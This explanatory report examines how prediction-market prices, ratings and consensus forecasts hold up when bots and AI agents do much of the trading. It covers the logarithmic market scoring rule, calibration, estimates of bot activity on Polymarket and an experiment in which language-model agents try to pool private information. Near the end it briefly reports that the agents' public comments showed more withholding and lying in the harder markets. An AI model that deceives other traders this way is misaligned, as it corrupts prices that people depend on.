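# Human reliance on prices, ratings and forecasts produced mainly by AI agents trading with each other

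## What prices, ratings and consensus estimates tell a reader

People often learn what strangers know from a single published number, such as a share price, a hotel's average star rating or the consensus forecast of a company's earnings. Each number combines input from many separate contributors, and a reader who has met none of them still treats it as evidence about the world. A public number that people use this way is a signal.

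Economists learned most of what they know about signals such as prices, ratings and consensus estimates from human markets and panels. AI agents are programs that use a learned model to decide and act without a person approving each step. They have begun to trade, rate and forecast alongside people, and many run on the same few models. Whether a signal stays useful once AI agents do most of the trading depends on why it was useful before.

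### Three kinds of signal

A market price is the figure at which a buyer and a seller agree to trade. Prices are easiest to read as forecasts in a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. A price of 76 cents is naturally read as a 76% chance that the event will happen, which is called the price's implied probability. EconoTimes' *Prediction Market Puts Odds of Another 2026 Fed Rate Increase at 76%* (2026) read a contract's price this way in its headline, and reported that the same contract had stood at 65% a day earlier.

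A household choosing between a fixed and a variable mortgage might act on a prediction market price, and so might a bank. *Using prediction market signals to improve forecasting* (Chandarana, Ahmed and Digwal, 2026), written for the consultancy EY-Parthenon, describes banks and financial technology firms that use these prices to forecast and to assess risk. In *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, a Federal Reserve staff paper that does not speak for the Fed, Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) compare prices on Kalshi, a regulated US exchange for event contracts, with surveys and with forecasts drawn from older financial markets. They judge the prices a valuable benchmark for researchers and policymakers, and Axios quotes them on the promise of such markets for "informing monetary policy decisions" (*Kalshi prediction market data earns vote of confidence in Fed paper*, 2026). Managers, regulators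 and the people who supply capital also learn from ordinary securities prices, as Galanis (2026) points out in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*. For some questions, such as the outcomes of geopolitical conflicts, a market may be the only public source of a probability (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025, *How manipulable are prediction markets?*).

An average rating is the mean of the scores customers or reviewers give a product, seller or place. Shoppers and travelers use it to choose, and platforms use it to decide which seller to list first. A simple average counts every score equally. Raters seldom earn anything for being accurate, and no later event proves a rating right or wrong. *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets* (Wang and Yu, 2026), a tutorial on how to pay for honest forecasts, discusses other questions that no later event can settle, such as whether a person is happy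 or which of two chatbots they prefer. One remedy, peer prediction, pays each person according to how well their answer predicts someone else's. It assumes that people's honest impressions of the same thing are related, and in its simplest version, whoever sets the payments must know in advance how closely they are related.

A consensus forecast is the average or median of a group of forecasters' published figures. The best-known example is Bloomberg's consensus estimates, which, according to the law firm Katten, combine Wall Street analysts' projections of earnings, revenue and cash flow for more than 18,000 companies. When a company reports a profit, investors compare it with the consensus to judge whether the news is good. Unlike ratings, these forecasts can eventually be checked against the company's accounts. But a plain average gives equal weight to an analyst who has studied the company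 for a month and one who has copied last quarter's figure.

Wang and Yu contrast markets with polls on these points. People in a market choose whether to take part, have influence in proportion to what they stake, and gain if they are right. A price can also reflect news within moments, whereas a poll can't reflect it until the next round. These are the reasons for treating a price as better than a survey of opinion, and they all assume that the people who trade know something worth staking money on.

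### Scattered knowledge

The argument that prices gather such knowledge is older than prediction markets. Hayek (1945) argued against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. A planner would need to know a vast number of facts about particular times and places, and no one person knows them all. They are scattered among people such as the shipper who fills half-empty steamers or the estate agent who hears of a passing opportunity.

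Hayek's example is tin. Suppose someone finds a new use for it, or a source of supply fails. A few people learn of this directly and buy more tin or turn to other suppliers, and the price rises. Tens of thousands of users then use less tin, though almost none of them learns, or needs to learn, why it became scarce. Hayek compared the price system to a telecommunications system in which producers watch a few pointers, as an engineer watches dials. He did not think it worked perfectly, but he was impressed that so many people moved in the right direction on so little information.

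The price of tin measures scarcity, however, while the price of a 76-cent contract is supposed to measure the chance of an event. Later writers extended Hayek's argument from scarcity to probability, some of them hastily. The economist Charles Manski complained that researchers who cited Hayek in support of market probabilities gave no formal account of how the market would produce them.

Galanis gives the intuition behind such an account. A trader who thinks the price is too high sells. Other traders see the price fall and consider what the seller might know. They revise their own estimates and trade in turn, which gives still others new information. This process, called information aggregation, combines what different traders privately know into one price. It is demanding because traders must reason about what others know and about what others think they know.

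### How a trade moves a price

On Kalshi a buyer needs a seller, as on a stock exchange. Other prediction markets use an automatic market maker, a formula that always quotes a price at which anyone can buy or sell. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) develops the standard one, the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), which can be used to calculate how a single trade changes the price.

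The formula keeps a count of the shares sold on each outcome, q_1 for yes and q_2 for no, and computes a cost function from them, with log as the natural logarithm:

C(q) = b log Σ exp(q_i/b)

A buyer pays the amount by which the purchase raises C. The price of outcome i at any moment is exp(q_i/b) divided by the sum of the same term over all outcomes, so the prices add up to 1. The constant b sets how much buying it takes to move the price.

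*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) used b = 100 for a test market of language models. With that value, before any trade, both share counts are zero, C is 100 × log 2 = 69.31, and yes and no shares each cost $0.50. Suppose a trader buys 40.5 yes shares. Since exp(0.405) is about 1.5, C rises to 100 × log 2.5 = 91.63, and the trader pays the difference, about $22.30. The new price of yes is 1.5/2.5 = $0.60. The trader paid an average of about $0.55 per share because the price rose during the purchase.

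This trader stops at 0.60 because, for someone who believes the event has a 60% chance, that price gives the highest expected profit. The table shows the result of stopping at four different prices. If the event does not happen, the trader loses the whole cost.

| Price at which the trader stops | Yes shares bought | Cost | Profit if the event happens | Expected profit at a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
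| 0.55 | 20.1 | $10.54 | $9.53 | $1.50 |
| 0.60 | 40.5 | $22.31 | $18.23 | $2.01 |
| 0.65 | 61.9 | $35.67 | $26.24 | $1.47 |
| 0.70 | 84.7 | $51.08 | $33.65 | −$0.24 |

A trader who stops before 0.60 gives up expected profit, and one who goes past it pays more for the extra shares than they think those shares are worth. Hanson designed the rule so that a trader who cares only about expected profit from the current trade does best by moving the price to their own probability, whatever it is. The market's operator pays for this information. With two outcomes and an opening price of 0.50, the operator can lose at most b log 2, here $69.31, however many people trade. A larger b makes the price steadier but increases the possible loss. At b = 1,000, moving the price from 0.50 to 0.60 would cost $223.

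If a second trader believes the chance is 45% and nothing restrains them, they buy "no" shares until "yes" costs 0.45. The price then matches their opinion and keeps no trace of the first trader's. The two opinions mix only if the second trader treats the earlier purchase as a hint and moderates their own view, or if they run out of money or willingness to take risks before the price reaches 0.45. Hanson relies partly on these limits, because each further change means taking on more risk, and eventually nobody wants to make another until new information arrives. The formula therefore rewards traders for contributing what they know, but the traders largely have to combine that information themselves.

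### Price and average belief

A price of 0.75 can mean that 75% of traders think the event more than 75% likely, and their average estimate need not be 75%. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2004) shows that this is so even under favorable assumptions. In its model, traders maximize expected profit, no single trader can move the price, and budgets are unrelated to beliefs. Traders whose probability is above the price spend their whole budget on yes, and those whose probability is below it spend everything on no. The market balances when the price equals the fraction of traders whose probability is higher than the price.

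That condition depends only on the share of traders on each side of the price, not on how far their beliefs are from it. If 60% of traders think an event is about 62% likely and the other 40% think it is about 10% likely, the price is 0.60 and the average belief is about 0.41. If the first group instead believes 98% and the second 58%, the price is still 0.60, but the average belief is 0.82. Manski proved that for a price p, the average belief can lie anywhere between p² and 2p − p². His example was a contract on the removal of Saddam Hussein by June 2003, which traded at 0.75 in early October 2002. In the model, this price is consistent with any average belief from 0.5625 to 0.9375. The interval is widest at a price of 0.50, where it runs from 0.25 to 0.75.

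If richer traders hold different views from poorer ones, the price gives more weight to the richer traders' views. If traders dislike risk, the price depends on their caution as well as their beliefs. Manski suggested that a survey might be a better way to learn what informed people expect, since researchers can sample respondents at random and see how much they disagree.

Some defenders of prediction markets responded to Manski by changing the model. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, found conditions under which price and average belief coincide, and a broad class of models in which the two are usually close. *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium* likewise traced the gap between price and average belief to the assumption that traders are indifferent to risk. Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets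 Mean* (2004) instead questioned whether anyone had claimed that the price was the average belief. It argued that proponents claim only that the price predicts the event well, which Manski had not disputed.

The second reply seems right, but it limits what a reader may conclude from a price. A journalist who writes that traders see a 75% chance is describing opinion, and has to account for Manski's interval. A household choosing a mortgage wants to know whether events priced at 75 cents happen three times in four, which can be checked against past outcomes.

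### Checking prices against outcomes

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a hundred contracts that each pay $1 when an event happens traded at 70 cents, and about 70 of them pay out, the price was well calibrated. If 83 pay out, the price was too low, and a reader who treated it as a 70% chance underestimated how likely the events were.

The second figure is close to a real one. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) examined 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and the blockchain-based exchange Polymarket. Prices on political events were too close to 50%, and on Kalshi a political contract priced at 70 cents a week before its result corresponded to a chance of about 83%. Prices on short-range weather contracts were too far from 50%. In another of Le's estimates, a Kalshi price of 75 cents corresponded to a chance of about 89%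 in politics and 69% in weather. The exact corrections are uncertain because Le attributes roughly half of the raw variation between categories to noise, but the political pattern appeared on both exchanges.

Calibration can also change during the life of a contract. In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) analyzed 23 million Kalshi trades on the winners of sports matches and found that prices were almost perfectly calibrated in the middle of a contract's life but poorly calibrated near expiry. Moshrefi also found that parlays, which pay only if every bet in a bundle wins, cost more than the prices of the individual bets implied, and that the excess grew with the number of bets.

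A perfectly calibrated forecaster can still be of little use. Suppose ten of twenty questions turn out yes. A forecaster who answers 50% every time is calibrated, since half of the events happen. Another says 90% on ten questions, nine of which turn out yes, and 10% on the other ten, one of which turns out yes. This forecaster is also calibrated, but tells the reader far more. The Brier score reflects this difference. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The first forecaster scores 0.5² = 0.25. The second misses by 0.1 on eighteen questions and by 0.9 on two, and so scores (18 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81)/20 = 0.09.

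Both measures need many events. If the 76-cent contract on interest rates does not pay out, the price was not necessarily wrong, because events with a 76% chance do not happen about one time in four. A reader therefore judges today's price by the record of similar earlier prices.

### When a price deserves belief

Such a record helps only if the conditions that produced it still hold. One condition is that some traders are informed, though they can be few. Galanis cites work by Bossaerts and colleagues on markets that use the LMSR, in which markets with a small minority of informed traders forecast better than markets with none. But in 664 experimental markets that Page and Siemroth studied, also cited by Galanis, prices reflected nearly all of the public information but less than half of traders' private information.

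The traders' mistakes have to differ as well. If ten people guess the weight of a parcel, some too high and some too low, much of the error cancels in the average. If all ten read the weight off the same faulty scale, the average is as wrong as a single reading, and their close agreement makes it look more accurate than it is.

Prices and ratings also depend on participants revealing what they know. Traders can make money by acting on their knowledge, an incentive that a hotel guest filling in a rating form mostly lacks. However, the LMSR guarantees that revealing a belief is the best strategy only for one trade at a time, so a trader who expects to trade again may prefer to withhold some information for now.

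Some people may want to distort the price. In the worked example, suppose the true chance is 50% and someone pushes the price to 0.60 to impress the public. They pay $22.31 for shares that have a 50% chance of returning $40.55, so their expected loss is only about $2. A well-informed trader can expect to earn the same $2 by pushing the price back. Distortion is costly where such traders are present and the stakes are large enough to interest them. A thinly traded market with a small b offers little protection.

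Last, a price's usefulness depends on settlement, the decision about what happened, which determines what each contract pays. Traders try to predict that decision, so if the contract is loosely worded or the judge is unreliable, a price may predict the decision well and still be a poor guide to the event itself. In Le's data, 98.6% of the Kalshi markets past their closing date had ended in a definite yes or no. This suggests that few were held up by disputes or delays, but it does not show that each answer was correct.

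Suppose most of the traders are copies of one model, or of three or four. Given the same news and instructions, the copies will estimate nearly the same probability. Under the LMSR, the first copy with enough money moves the price to that estimate, and the rest have no reason to trade. If each copy has a small budget, a thousand copies will move the price closer to their shared estimate than ten would, but this does not make the price more accurate. Human traders also read the same newspapers and make common mistakes, so the difference is one of degree. It can be measured by error correlation, the extent to which two forecasters tend to be wrong on the same questions.

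An owner can give one copy information that no other agent has, such as a shop's daily sales or a reading from a local weather station. That copy is then in roughly the same position as Hayek's shipper. Whether its information spreads depends on whether other agents can infer it from its trades. Its incentive differs from the shipper's, because the profit goes to the owner and the agent pursues it only as far as its training and instructions direct. A false report that misleads one copy can probably mislead them all at once, including those that would otherwise have earned the $2 for correcting the price.

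Outsiders may not be able to see any of this. Trading volume and the number of active accounts can both rise while the number of independent opinions stays the same. The market's record may not help either, since good calibration over years of mostly human trading reflects the judgment of different traders.

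## How much of the trading AI agents do

Bots, meaning automated traders of any kind, now make most of the trades on the prediction market Polymarket. Nobody has published a credible count of how many use a language model, and most seem to follow fixed rules, so prices produced mainly by AI agents are still a projection.

### From fixed rules to chatbot advice

The simplest bots follow rules that a person wrote, and can trade without estimating whether an event will happen. One rule is to buy both yes and no whenever the pair costs less than $1. If yes costs 47 cents and no costs 50, the bot pays 97 cents for a pair that will return $1 whatever happens. Finance Magnates' *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* describes most automated trading in prediction markets as arbitrage of this sort, including between Polymarket and Kalshi. Other bots quote prices at which people can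 trade, and some copy accounts that seem to belong to insiders.

The programmer gives a reinforcement-learning trader a goal, such as profit minus penalties for risk and trading costs, and the program learns by trial and error which trades achieve it. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026) trains agents this way to imitate different types of trader, then applies what they learned to market data to estimate how intensely each type would be trading on a given day. The method estimates what such traders would do, so it can't identify who actually traded.

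A language-model agent can read the news and a contract's wording, make an estimate and trade on it. *Prediction Arena* (2026) tests such agents with real money on Kalshi and Polymarket. On Polymarket, they can store beliefs about events and plans for later rounds of trading. Olas, a crypto project, offers a commercial agent called Polystrat. According to Olas' *Introducing Polystrat, an AI Agent That Trades Polymarket on Autopilot*, the agent monitors markets and trades independently within permissions its user grants.

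A person who asks a chatbot about a company and then buys its shares is not a bot, but thousands of people who ask the same chatbot may all pick up its mistakes, just as agents built on the same model would. This influence matters most for shared errors, and it is the hardest to measure because trading records don't include the chatbot's advice or the model behind an agent.

### Counting bots on a public ledger

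Most estimates of automated trading concern Polymarket, because its trades settle on a public blockchain where anyone can see the activity of each trading account, or wallet. Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) notes that Kalshi doesn't make this kind of data available. The blockchain doesn't label bots, so researchers infer which wallets are automated from their trading patterns.

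Joshua Della Vedova, a business school professor at the University of San Diego, counts a wallet as a bot if it averages at least 50 trades per active day or makes 1,000 trades in all. Bloomberg applied this definition in April 2026 to about two million wallets active since the start of 2025. Silverman, Popper and Patino report in *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains* that the typical bot made 89 trades per active day, compared with 2.2 for other wallets. PYMNTS's *Most Polymarket Users Lose Money as Top Accounts Win Big* reports that 5% of wallets accounted for 75% of trading volume in Bloomberg's analysis.

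*How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026), by the blockchain data company Bitquery, applies a stricter test to trades from September 2025 to August 2026. It counts a wallet as machine-run if, within one month, the wallet placed orders in all 24 hours of at least one day and typically waited less than a minute between orders. Bitquery also tried a looser version that timed completed trades, which can result from orders a person placed earlier.

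| Analysis | Test for a bot | Share of wallets | Share of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silverman and colleagues | 50 trades per active day, or 1,000 in all | 5% | 75% of volume |
| Bitquery, strict | Orders around the clock, under a minute apart | 0.5% | 63% of trades, 28% of money |
| Bitquery, looser | Completed trades around the clock, under a minute apart | 0.7% | 44% of money |

The estimates cover different periods, but their different definitions of a bot probably explain much of the gap. Bloomberg's data covered about 16 months, so a person who made just over two trades a day would reach 1,000 and count as a bot. In Pew Research Center's sample of nearly 12,000 accounts from busy markets, 11% made at least 1,000 trades in only six weeks. Bitquery's strict test undercounts bots because it misses any that pause or trade slowly. Either definition would classify an AI agent that made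 three carefully researched trades a week as a person.

Studies also measure trading volume differently. One study puts the value of 588 million Polymarket trades at $67 billion, while *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) puts the same trades at $24.6 billion, counting only what buyers paid. In the latter study's data, cryptocurrency contracts make up 67% of purchases but 25% of the money, so a count of trades gives great weight to small crypto bets. Some volume also comes from wash trading, in which traders create activity without taking real risk. Columbia University researchers estimated that it averaged 25% of all buying and selling on Polymarket over three years, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Volume Inflated by 'Artificial' Activity, Study Finds* (2025).

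For someone reading a price, the bots' share of trading in that type of contract matters more than their average share across the exchange. Bitquery found that machine-run wallets accounted for 55% of the money traded in the last 15 minutes before a market settled, but only 16% of the money traded more than a week before. Bots may therefore have much less influence on the price of an election contract months before it settles than on the price of a five-minute bet on bitcoin.

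Machines' share of the money traded rose from about 16% in September 2025 to about 31% in August 2026, when machines were on at least one side of 49% of the money traded. If the 31% counts both sides of every trade, machines were trading with each other in about 13% of the total (2 × 31 − 49). The true figure is probably higher because the test for identifying machines is strict, but it includes bots of every kind, not only AI agents.

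Wallets also don't correspond one-to-one with people or models. One trader may use several wallets, sometimes on opposite sides of the same contract, and several people may share one. A company could run one model through a thousand wallets, or replace the model behind a wallet without leaving a trace on the blockchain. Bitquery found that the ten largest machine-run wallets did only about a sixth of the machines' trading, and concluded that the machines belonged to many owners rather than one firm. That may be true, but trading could be spread across wallets in the same way even if all the owners' programs used one model.

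### How bots make money

The research mostly suggests that the bots win for reasons other than forecasting better than everyone else, so their growing share is not necessarily good news for people who rely on the price.

On Polymarket a trader can post a limit order, which offers to buy or sell at a stated price and waits for someone to accept. A trader in a hurry can instead send a market order, which accepts the best offer available. Suppose a market maker offers to buy yes shares at 48 cents and sell them at 52. Each time one person sells to the market maker and another buys, the market maker earns 4 cents a share without needing a view on the event. But if news raises the event's probability to 70% before the market maker updates the offer, someone will buy at 52 cents and the market maker will lose an expected 18 cents a share. Software can update offers faster than a person can, and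 it can do so at any hour.

*Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) studied 588 million Polymarket trades and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. Successful traders posted limit orders at prices that proved favorable once the outcome was known, while unsuccessful traders tended to use market orders. The behavior of the most successful accounts suggested that insider trading was unlikely to explain their gains. But the biggest losers also act as market makers, posting offers for others to take, according to Investments & Wealth Review's *Predictably Unprofitable* (2026), which summarizes a discussion with three of the researchers.

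Della Vedova reached a similar conclusion from 222 million trades. Bots picked the right side 49.9% of the time and earned $133 million, while retail traders picked it 51.3% of the time and lost money. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* attributes roughly 70% of the bots' advantage to timing. Bots entered on average more than eight days before a contract settled, compared with about three days for casual traders. A person who buys at 85 cents after most of the news is out will usually be right, but needs to be right more than 85% of the time to profit.

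Della Vedova compared each group's accuracy with the accuracy implied by the prices it paid, and no group did better than its prices implied. The 49.9% figure alone is weak evidence that bots know nothing about events, because a trader who buys only 10-cent contracts and is right 15% of the time is a very good forecaster.

Much of the bots' trading volume therefore carries little information about the events being forecast. Bots can still be useful to someone reading the prices, because market makers that adjust their offers after each trade help bring other people's information into the price. Some traders also seem to be skilled forecasters. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe cite work by Gómez-Cram and colleagues, who identified a small group of persistently skilled traders whose trading is associated with more accurate prices afterward.

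In Bloomberg's analysis, the bots gained $131 million as a group, but most of them lost money. The profits went mostly to 823 accounts that each made more than $100,000. Bitquery examined markets that opened and settled within nine days in August 2026 and found that the machine-run wallets lost about $473,000 before fees and $2.8 million after them. About 34% of those wallets made a profit, compared with 38% of all others.

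### The claim that AI agents make up 30% of volume

Company blogs and news sites often report that AI agents account for 30% of the prediction market, but the figure has no clear origin. The earliest version found is in *The Great Prediction War* (Noda, 2026), a January 25 post on the blog of BlockEden, which sells blockchain infrastructure to developers. Noda writes both that AI agents execute over 30% of trades and that they contribute over 30% of volume, without naming a source for either claim. Two weeks later, in *Prediction Markets Hit $5.9B*, Noda (2026) repeated the figure for volume, used "AI agents" and "autonomous trading algorithms" interchangeably, and suggested that the share could reach 50–70% within years.

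By March the figure was being given as a share of wallets. *AI agents are quietly rewriting prediction market trading*, a CoinDesk article, reported that more than 30% of Polymarket wallets were using AI agents. It credited the analytics platform LayerHub, which does not appear to have published the data or method behind this. The change of unit matters because a group's share of wallets can be very different from its share of trades or money. In Bitquery's data, machine-run wallets were 0.5% of wallets but made 63% of trades and moved 28% of the money.

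That last figure is close to 30%, so the claim may be roughly right for the money traded by bots in general. No comparable evidence supports it for AI agents. According to the CoinDesk article, Polystrat, one of the few products that clearly qualifies, made just over 4,200 trades in about its first month. Polymarket averaged about 140 million trades a month in Bitquery's data, so Polystrat's share was around 0.003%. Other AI agents are surely trading without publicity, but they would need to be vastly more active than Polystrat to reach 30%. In *70% of the profits from the head wallet come from bots*, an essay for the investment firm IOSG Ventures, Jeff (2026) also accepts that bots dominate but argues that AI has not yet taken over.

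Products for ordinary investors could raise AI agents' share of trading. Robinhood, a US brokerage app, began letting customers' agents trade in May 2026. *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a product for trading Kalshi's contracts that the investing app Public launched that September. A customer tells Public's AI what they want, and the AI turns the request into fixed rules, such as selling an investment when the odds of an interest rate cut fall below some level. The customer must approve the rules before they take effect, and the agent cannot trade outside them.

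Public calls this an AI agent, but once the customer has approved the plan, a rule-following bot that a language model helped to write does the trading. The bot does not form new views on matters such as interest rates. Customers who make similar requests may still end up with similar rules, and so trade at the same moment for the same reason. Agents that decide for themselves what to buy would also add their own estimates to the price.

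### Trading when ChatGPT fails

Wallet records don't show who trades on a chatbot's advice, but researchers can look for this trading by studying outages. If trading falls below its usual level when ChatGPT stops working unexpectedly, some of the usual trading probably depended on ChatGPT. Researchers have used the same approach to study herding, in which traders follow others instead of their own information.

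*Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) applied the method to US stocks. It found eight major outages during trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting from about 18 minutes to four hours. Trading volume fell by roughly 10% of its average level, according to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article from the researchers' university. Ordinary daily patterns are unlikely to explain the drop, because the outages fell on different days and at different times. The researchers also checked the news to make sure no other services had failed at the same time.

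The decline began only about 30 minutes into an outage. Programs that needed ChatGPT to place orders would have stopped at once, so the researchers concluded that investors were mostly using it to process information before deciding on trades. The effect was stronger for companies with fresh news and those with more shares held by short-term institutional investors.

The 10% does not measure AI's share of trading. Some investors may have postponed trades until the service returned, which would make their dependence look greater than it was. Others may have got the answers they needed before the outage began, which would make their dependence look smaller. The study also can't show what investors asked ChatGPT or whether they followed its advice. Repeating the study now would be harder because someone who loses access to one chatbot can switch to another.

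During the outages, prices also varied less and responded less to individual trades, as one would expect if informed investors were temporarily trading less. Over longer periods, Cheng and colleagues found that AI-assisted trading made share prices more informative, meaning roughly that they better reflected the companies' underlying value. This is good evidence that AI advice doesn't necessarily make prices worse. However, it comes from a period when ChatGPT was less than a year old and people still made the decisions, each adding their own knowledge to what the chatbot told them. An agent that trades without a person's judgment may have no such knowledge to add unless its owner supplies it.

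## Whether AI agents can pool private information by trading

When an owner gives an AI agent private information, it helps people who read the price only if other agents notice the trade, work out what the trader probably knew, and trade differently as a result. Galanis tested this in 2026 with about 4,000 small markets among AI agents. The agents usually succeeded when each had to draw only one conclusion from another's trade. Prices were less accurate when conclusions had to build on one another, and in the hardest markets the typical price was no better than a coin toss.

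### How a trade carries information

Every market in the experiment is about whether a fictional company will make a profit of more than 1 million next quarter. This depends on whether its sales hit a target in each of three countries, A, B and C. Each country has a 50% chance of hitting its target, whatever happens in the other two. Three traders take turns, and all of them know the rules, including which trader has information about which country.

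In the easy market, the contract pays 1 if at least two countries hit their targets. The first trader knows only about A, the second about B and the third about C. Suppose all three countries hit their targets. The first trader knows that the contract will pay unless B and C both missed, which has a 25% chance, and so trades until the price is 0.75. If A had missed, the first trader would have moved the price to 0.25 instead, so the other two can infer that A hit its target. The second trader, who knows that B did too, is now certain that the contract will pay and pushes the price to 1, which the third trader has no reason to change.

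In the hard market, the contract pays only if all three countries hit their targets. The first trader moves the price to 0.25, the second to 0.50 and the third to 1. The third trader has to interpret two moves and trust that the second trader understood the first. The medium market has the same rule, but country C missed its target. The third trader knows that the contract will pay nothing and can ignore everyone else's trades.

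### The dirty faces puzzle

The very hard market is a version of a logic puzzle about children with dirty faces, often told with hats instead. Three girls each wear a red or a white hat, and each can see only the other two hats. All three hats are red. A teacher asks each girl in turn whether she knows the color of her own hat. All three say no, and nobody learns anything from their answers, because each girl would have said no whatever she saw.

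The teacher then announces that at least one hat is red and asks again.

1. The first girl would know that her hat was red if she saw two white ones. She says that she doesn't know, so everyone learns that the second and third hats are not both white.
2. The second girl has heard this. If she saw a white hat on the third girl, she would conclude that her own was red. She also says that she doesn't know, so the third hat must be red.
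3. The third girl announces that her hat is red.

The teacher's announcement makes it common knowledge that there is a red hat, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Before the announcement, all three girls could see a red hat, but the third girl couldn't rule out that her own hat was white. If it was, the second girl couldn't rule out that hers was white too, in which case the first girl would have seen no red hat.

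In the very hard market, the contract pays only if exactly two countries hit their targets, and each trader knows about two countries but not the third. All three countries hit, so the contract will pay nothing. The first trader knows that B and C hit, so from that trader's view the contract pays only if A missed, and the right price is 0.50. If B and C had both missed, the first trader would have known that the contract couldn't pay and would have pushed the price to 0. Because the first trader didn't do that, everyone can rule out that B and C both missed.

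The second trader knows that A and C hit, also estimates 50%, and leaves the price unchanged. If C had missed, this trader would have worked out that B hit, known the answer, and moved the price to 1 or 0. The third trader, who already knows about A and B, can push the price to 0 only by inferring from the unchanged price that C hit its target.

| Market | The contract pays if | Countries that hit | Correct price after each of the first three turns |
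|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two countries hit | A, B and C | 0.75, 1, 1 |
| Medium | All three hit | A and B | 0.25, 0.50, 0 |
| Hard | All three hit | A, B and C | 0.25, 0.50, 1 |
| Very hard | Exactly two hit | A, B and C | 0.50, 0.50, 0 |

### When rational traders must reach the true value

With some contracts, even traders who reason perfectly can fail to pool their information. In an example adapted from Ostrovsky (2012), *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, a contract pays $1 if two coins match, and each of two traders sees one coin. Whichever side a trader sees, the chance of a match is 50%. At a price of $0.50, neither trades, and neither learns anything from the other's inaction. The price can therefore stay at $0.50 forever, even though the traders' combined information shows whether the coins match.

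A contract is separable if this deadlock can't occur. As long as the contract's value is uncertain, some trader may have information that puts their estimate above or below the price, whatever beliefs the traders start with.

In Ostrovsky's test for this, each thing a trader might privately know is given a positive or negative number, and the numbers for all the traders are added up. A contract that pays 1 or 0 is separable if some choice of numbers makes the total positive whenever it pays and negative whenever it doesn't. In the easy market, +1 for a hit and −1 for a miss works. In the very hard market, Galanis assigns −1 to a trader who knows of two hits, +4 to one who knows of a single hit and −10 to one who knows of none. The total is then −3 if all three countries hit, 7 if two did, −2 if one did and −30 if none did, so it is positive only when the contract pays. No numbers work for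 the coins. The two matching results together use each of the four numbers once, and so do the two results that don't match. Both pairs of totals therefore have the same sum, so one pair can't both be positive while the other pair are both negative.

Ostrovsky proved that if a contract is separable and the traders are rational, the price converges on the value that their combined information implies. This holds in every equilibrium, where each trader's strategy is a best reply to the others', even if some traders withhold information for a while. Suppose an outsider watches every trade and updates their beliefs, which eventually settle. If they settled while the contract's value was still in doubt, separability would mean that some trader could expect a profit from moving the price, and a rational trader would do so. Chen, Ruberry and Vaughan (2012), in *Designing Informative Securities*,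 add that traders who care only about their current trade bring the price to that value in a finite number of rounds.

Contracts on whether a total will exceed some level are separable when each trader knows one part of the total, but contracts on whether it will fall within a range may not be. For example, if two traders each know whether a different country hit its target, a contract that pays when exactly one country did so recreates the coin problem. This matters in practice because prediction markets sell many contracts on ranges, such as ranges of temperatures and inflation rates.

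All four of Galanis's contracts are separable, so if traders are rational, the price should reach the true value in every market, however hard it is. If the final price is wrong, the traders reasoned or traded badly.

### How the AI agents traded

Galanis used eight models, from small ones that run on a local computer to GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. There were twelve teams of three agents. Eight teams consisted of copies of one model, and the other four combined different models. The copies had different private information, so even a single-model team had information to pool. Each agent started with £1,000 of experimental money and traded through the LMSR with b = 100, as in the earlier worked example. At every turn, it received the rules, its private information, the trade history, its own earlier notes and a calculation of how far various purchases would move the price.

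The first wave, in January 2026, had 1,772 markets. The median price of the correct outcome was 0.91 across all markets, but it was close to 1 in the easy and medium markets, 0.73 in the hard market and 0.50 in the very hard market. Individual prices varied a lot. Even in the easy market, about three in ten finished more than 0.1 from the true value.

In 9.4% of the three-round medium markets, the price of the correct outcome finished at almost zero, even though the third agent, which traded last, knew for certain that the yes contract would pay nothing. That agent could have cut the price of yes from nearly 1 to 0.01 for about £460. It must have misread the rules or failed to turn what it knew into a sensible trade, so these mistakes did not come from misinterpreting other agents' trades.

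The log of one easy market shows how that can happen. The first agent correctly put the chance of yes at 75%, then bought 534 shares and pushed the price from 0.50 to about 0.995. In its private notes it described this price as still below its estimate. It paid about £465 for shares that had an expected value of about £400 by its own estimate. If it had stopped at 0.75, it would have paid about £69 and expected a profit of £13. The other two agents then bought 500 shares each at £1.00. On its next turn, the first agent wondered whether they had good news or whether its own large purchase had made them overconfident. All three countries had hit their targets, so a price near 1 was correct, but the price reached that level when only the first agent had traded, and that agent knew about only one country.

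A good result can therefore come from bad reasoning. The least capable teams drifted toward a price of about 0.75 in both the hard and the very hard markets, though the true values were 1 and 0 respectively. Galanis attributes their apparent success in the hard market to noisy trading. The experiment used only one set of facts for each type of market, so an agent that just buys yes after good news will look skilled in some markets and foolish in others. Repeating each type of market with different facts would help distinguish agents that follow this habit from those that infer the true value.

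### Comments, time and feedback

In half of the markets, the agents could post public comments. Rational traders could pool their information by trading alone, but these agents often failed to. Three honest comments would have settled the question, but allowing comments made no measurable difference to accuracy. The agents' private notes averaged 83.5 words and their public comments 40. Another model judged the comments and found more withholding and lying in the three harder markets than in the easy one.

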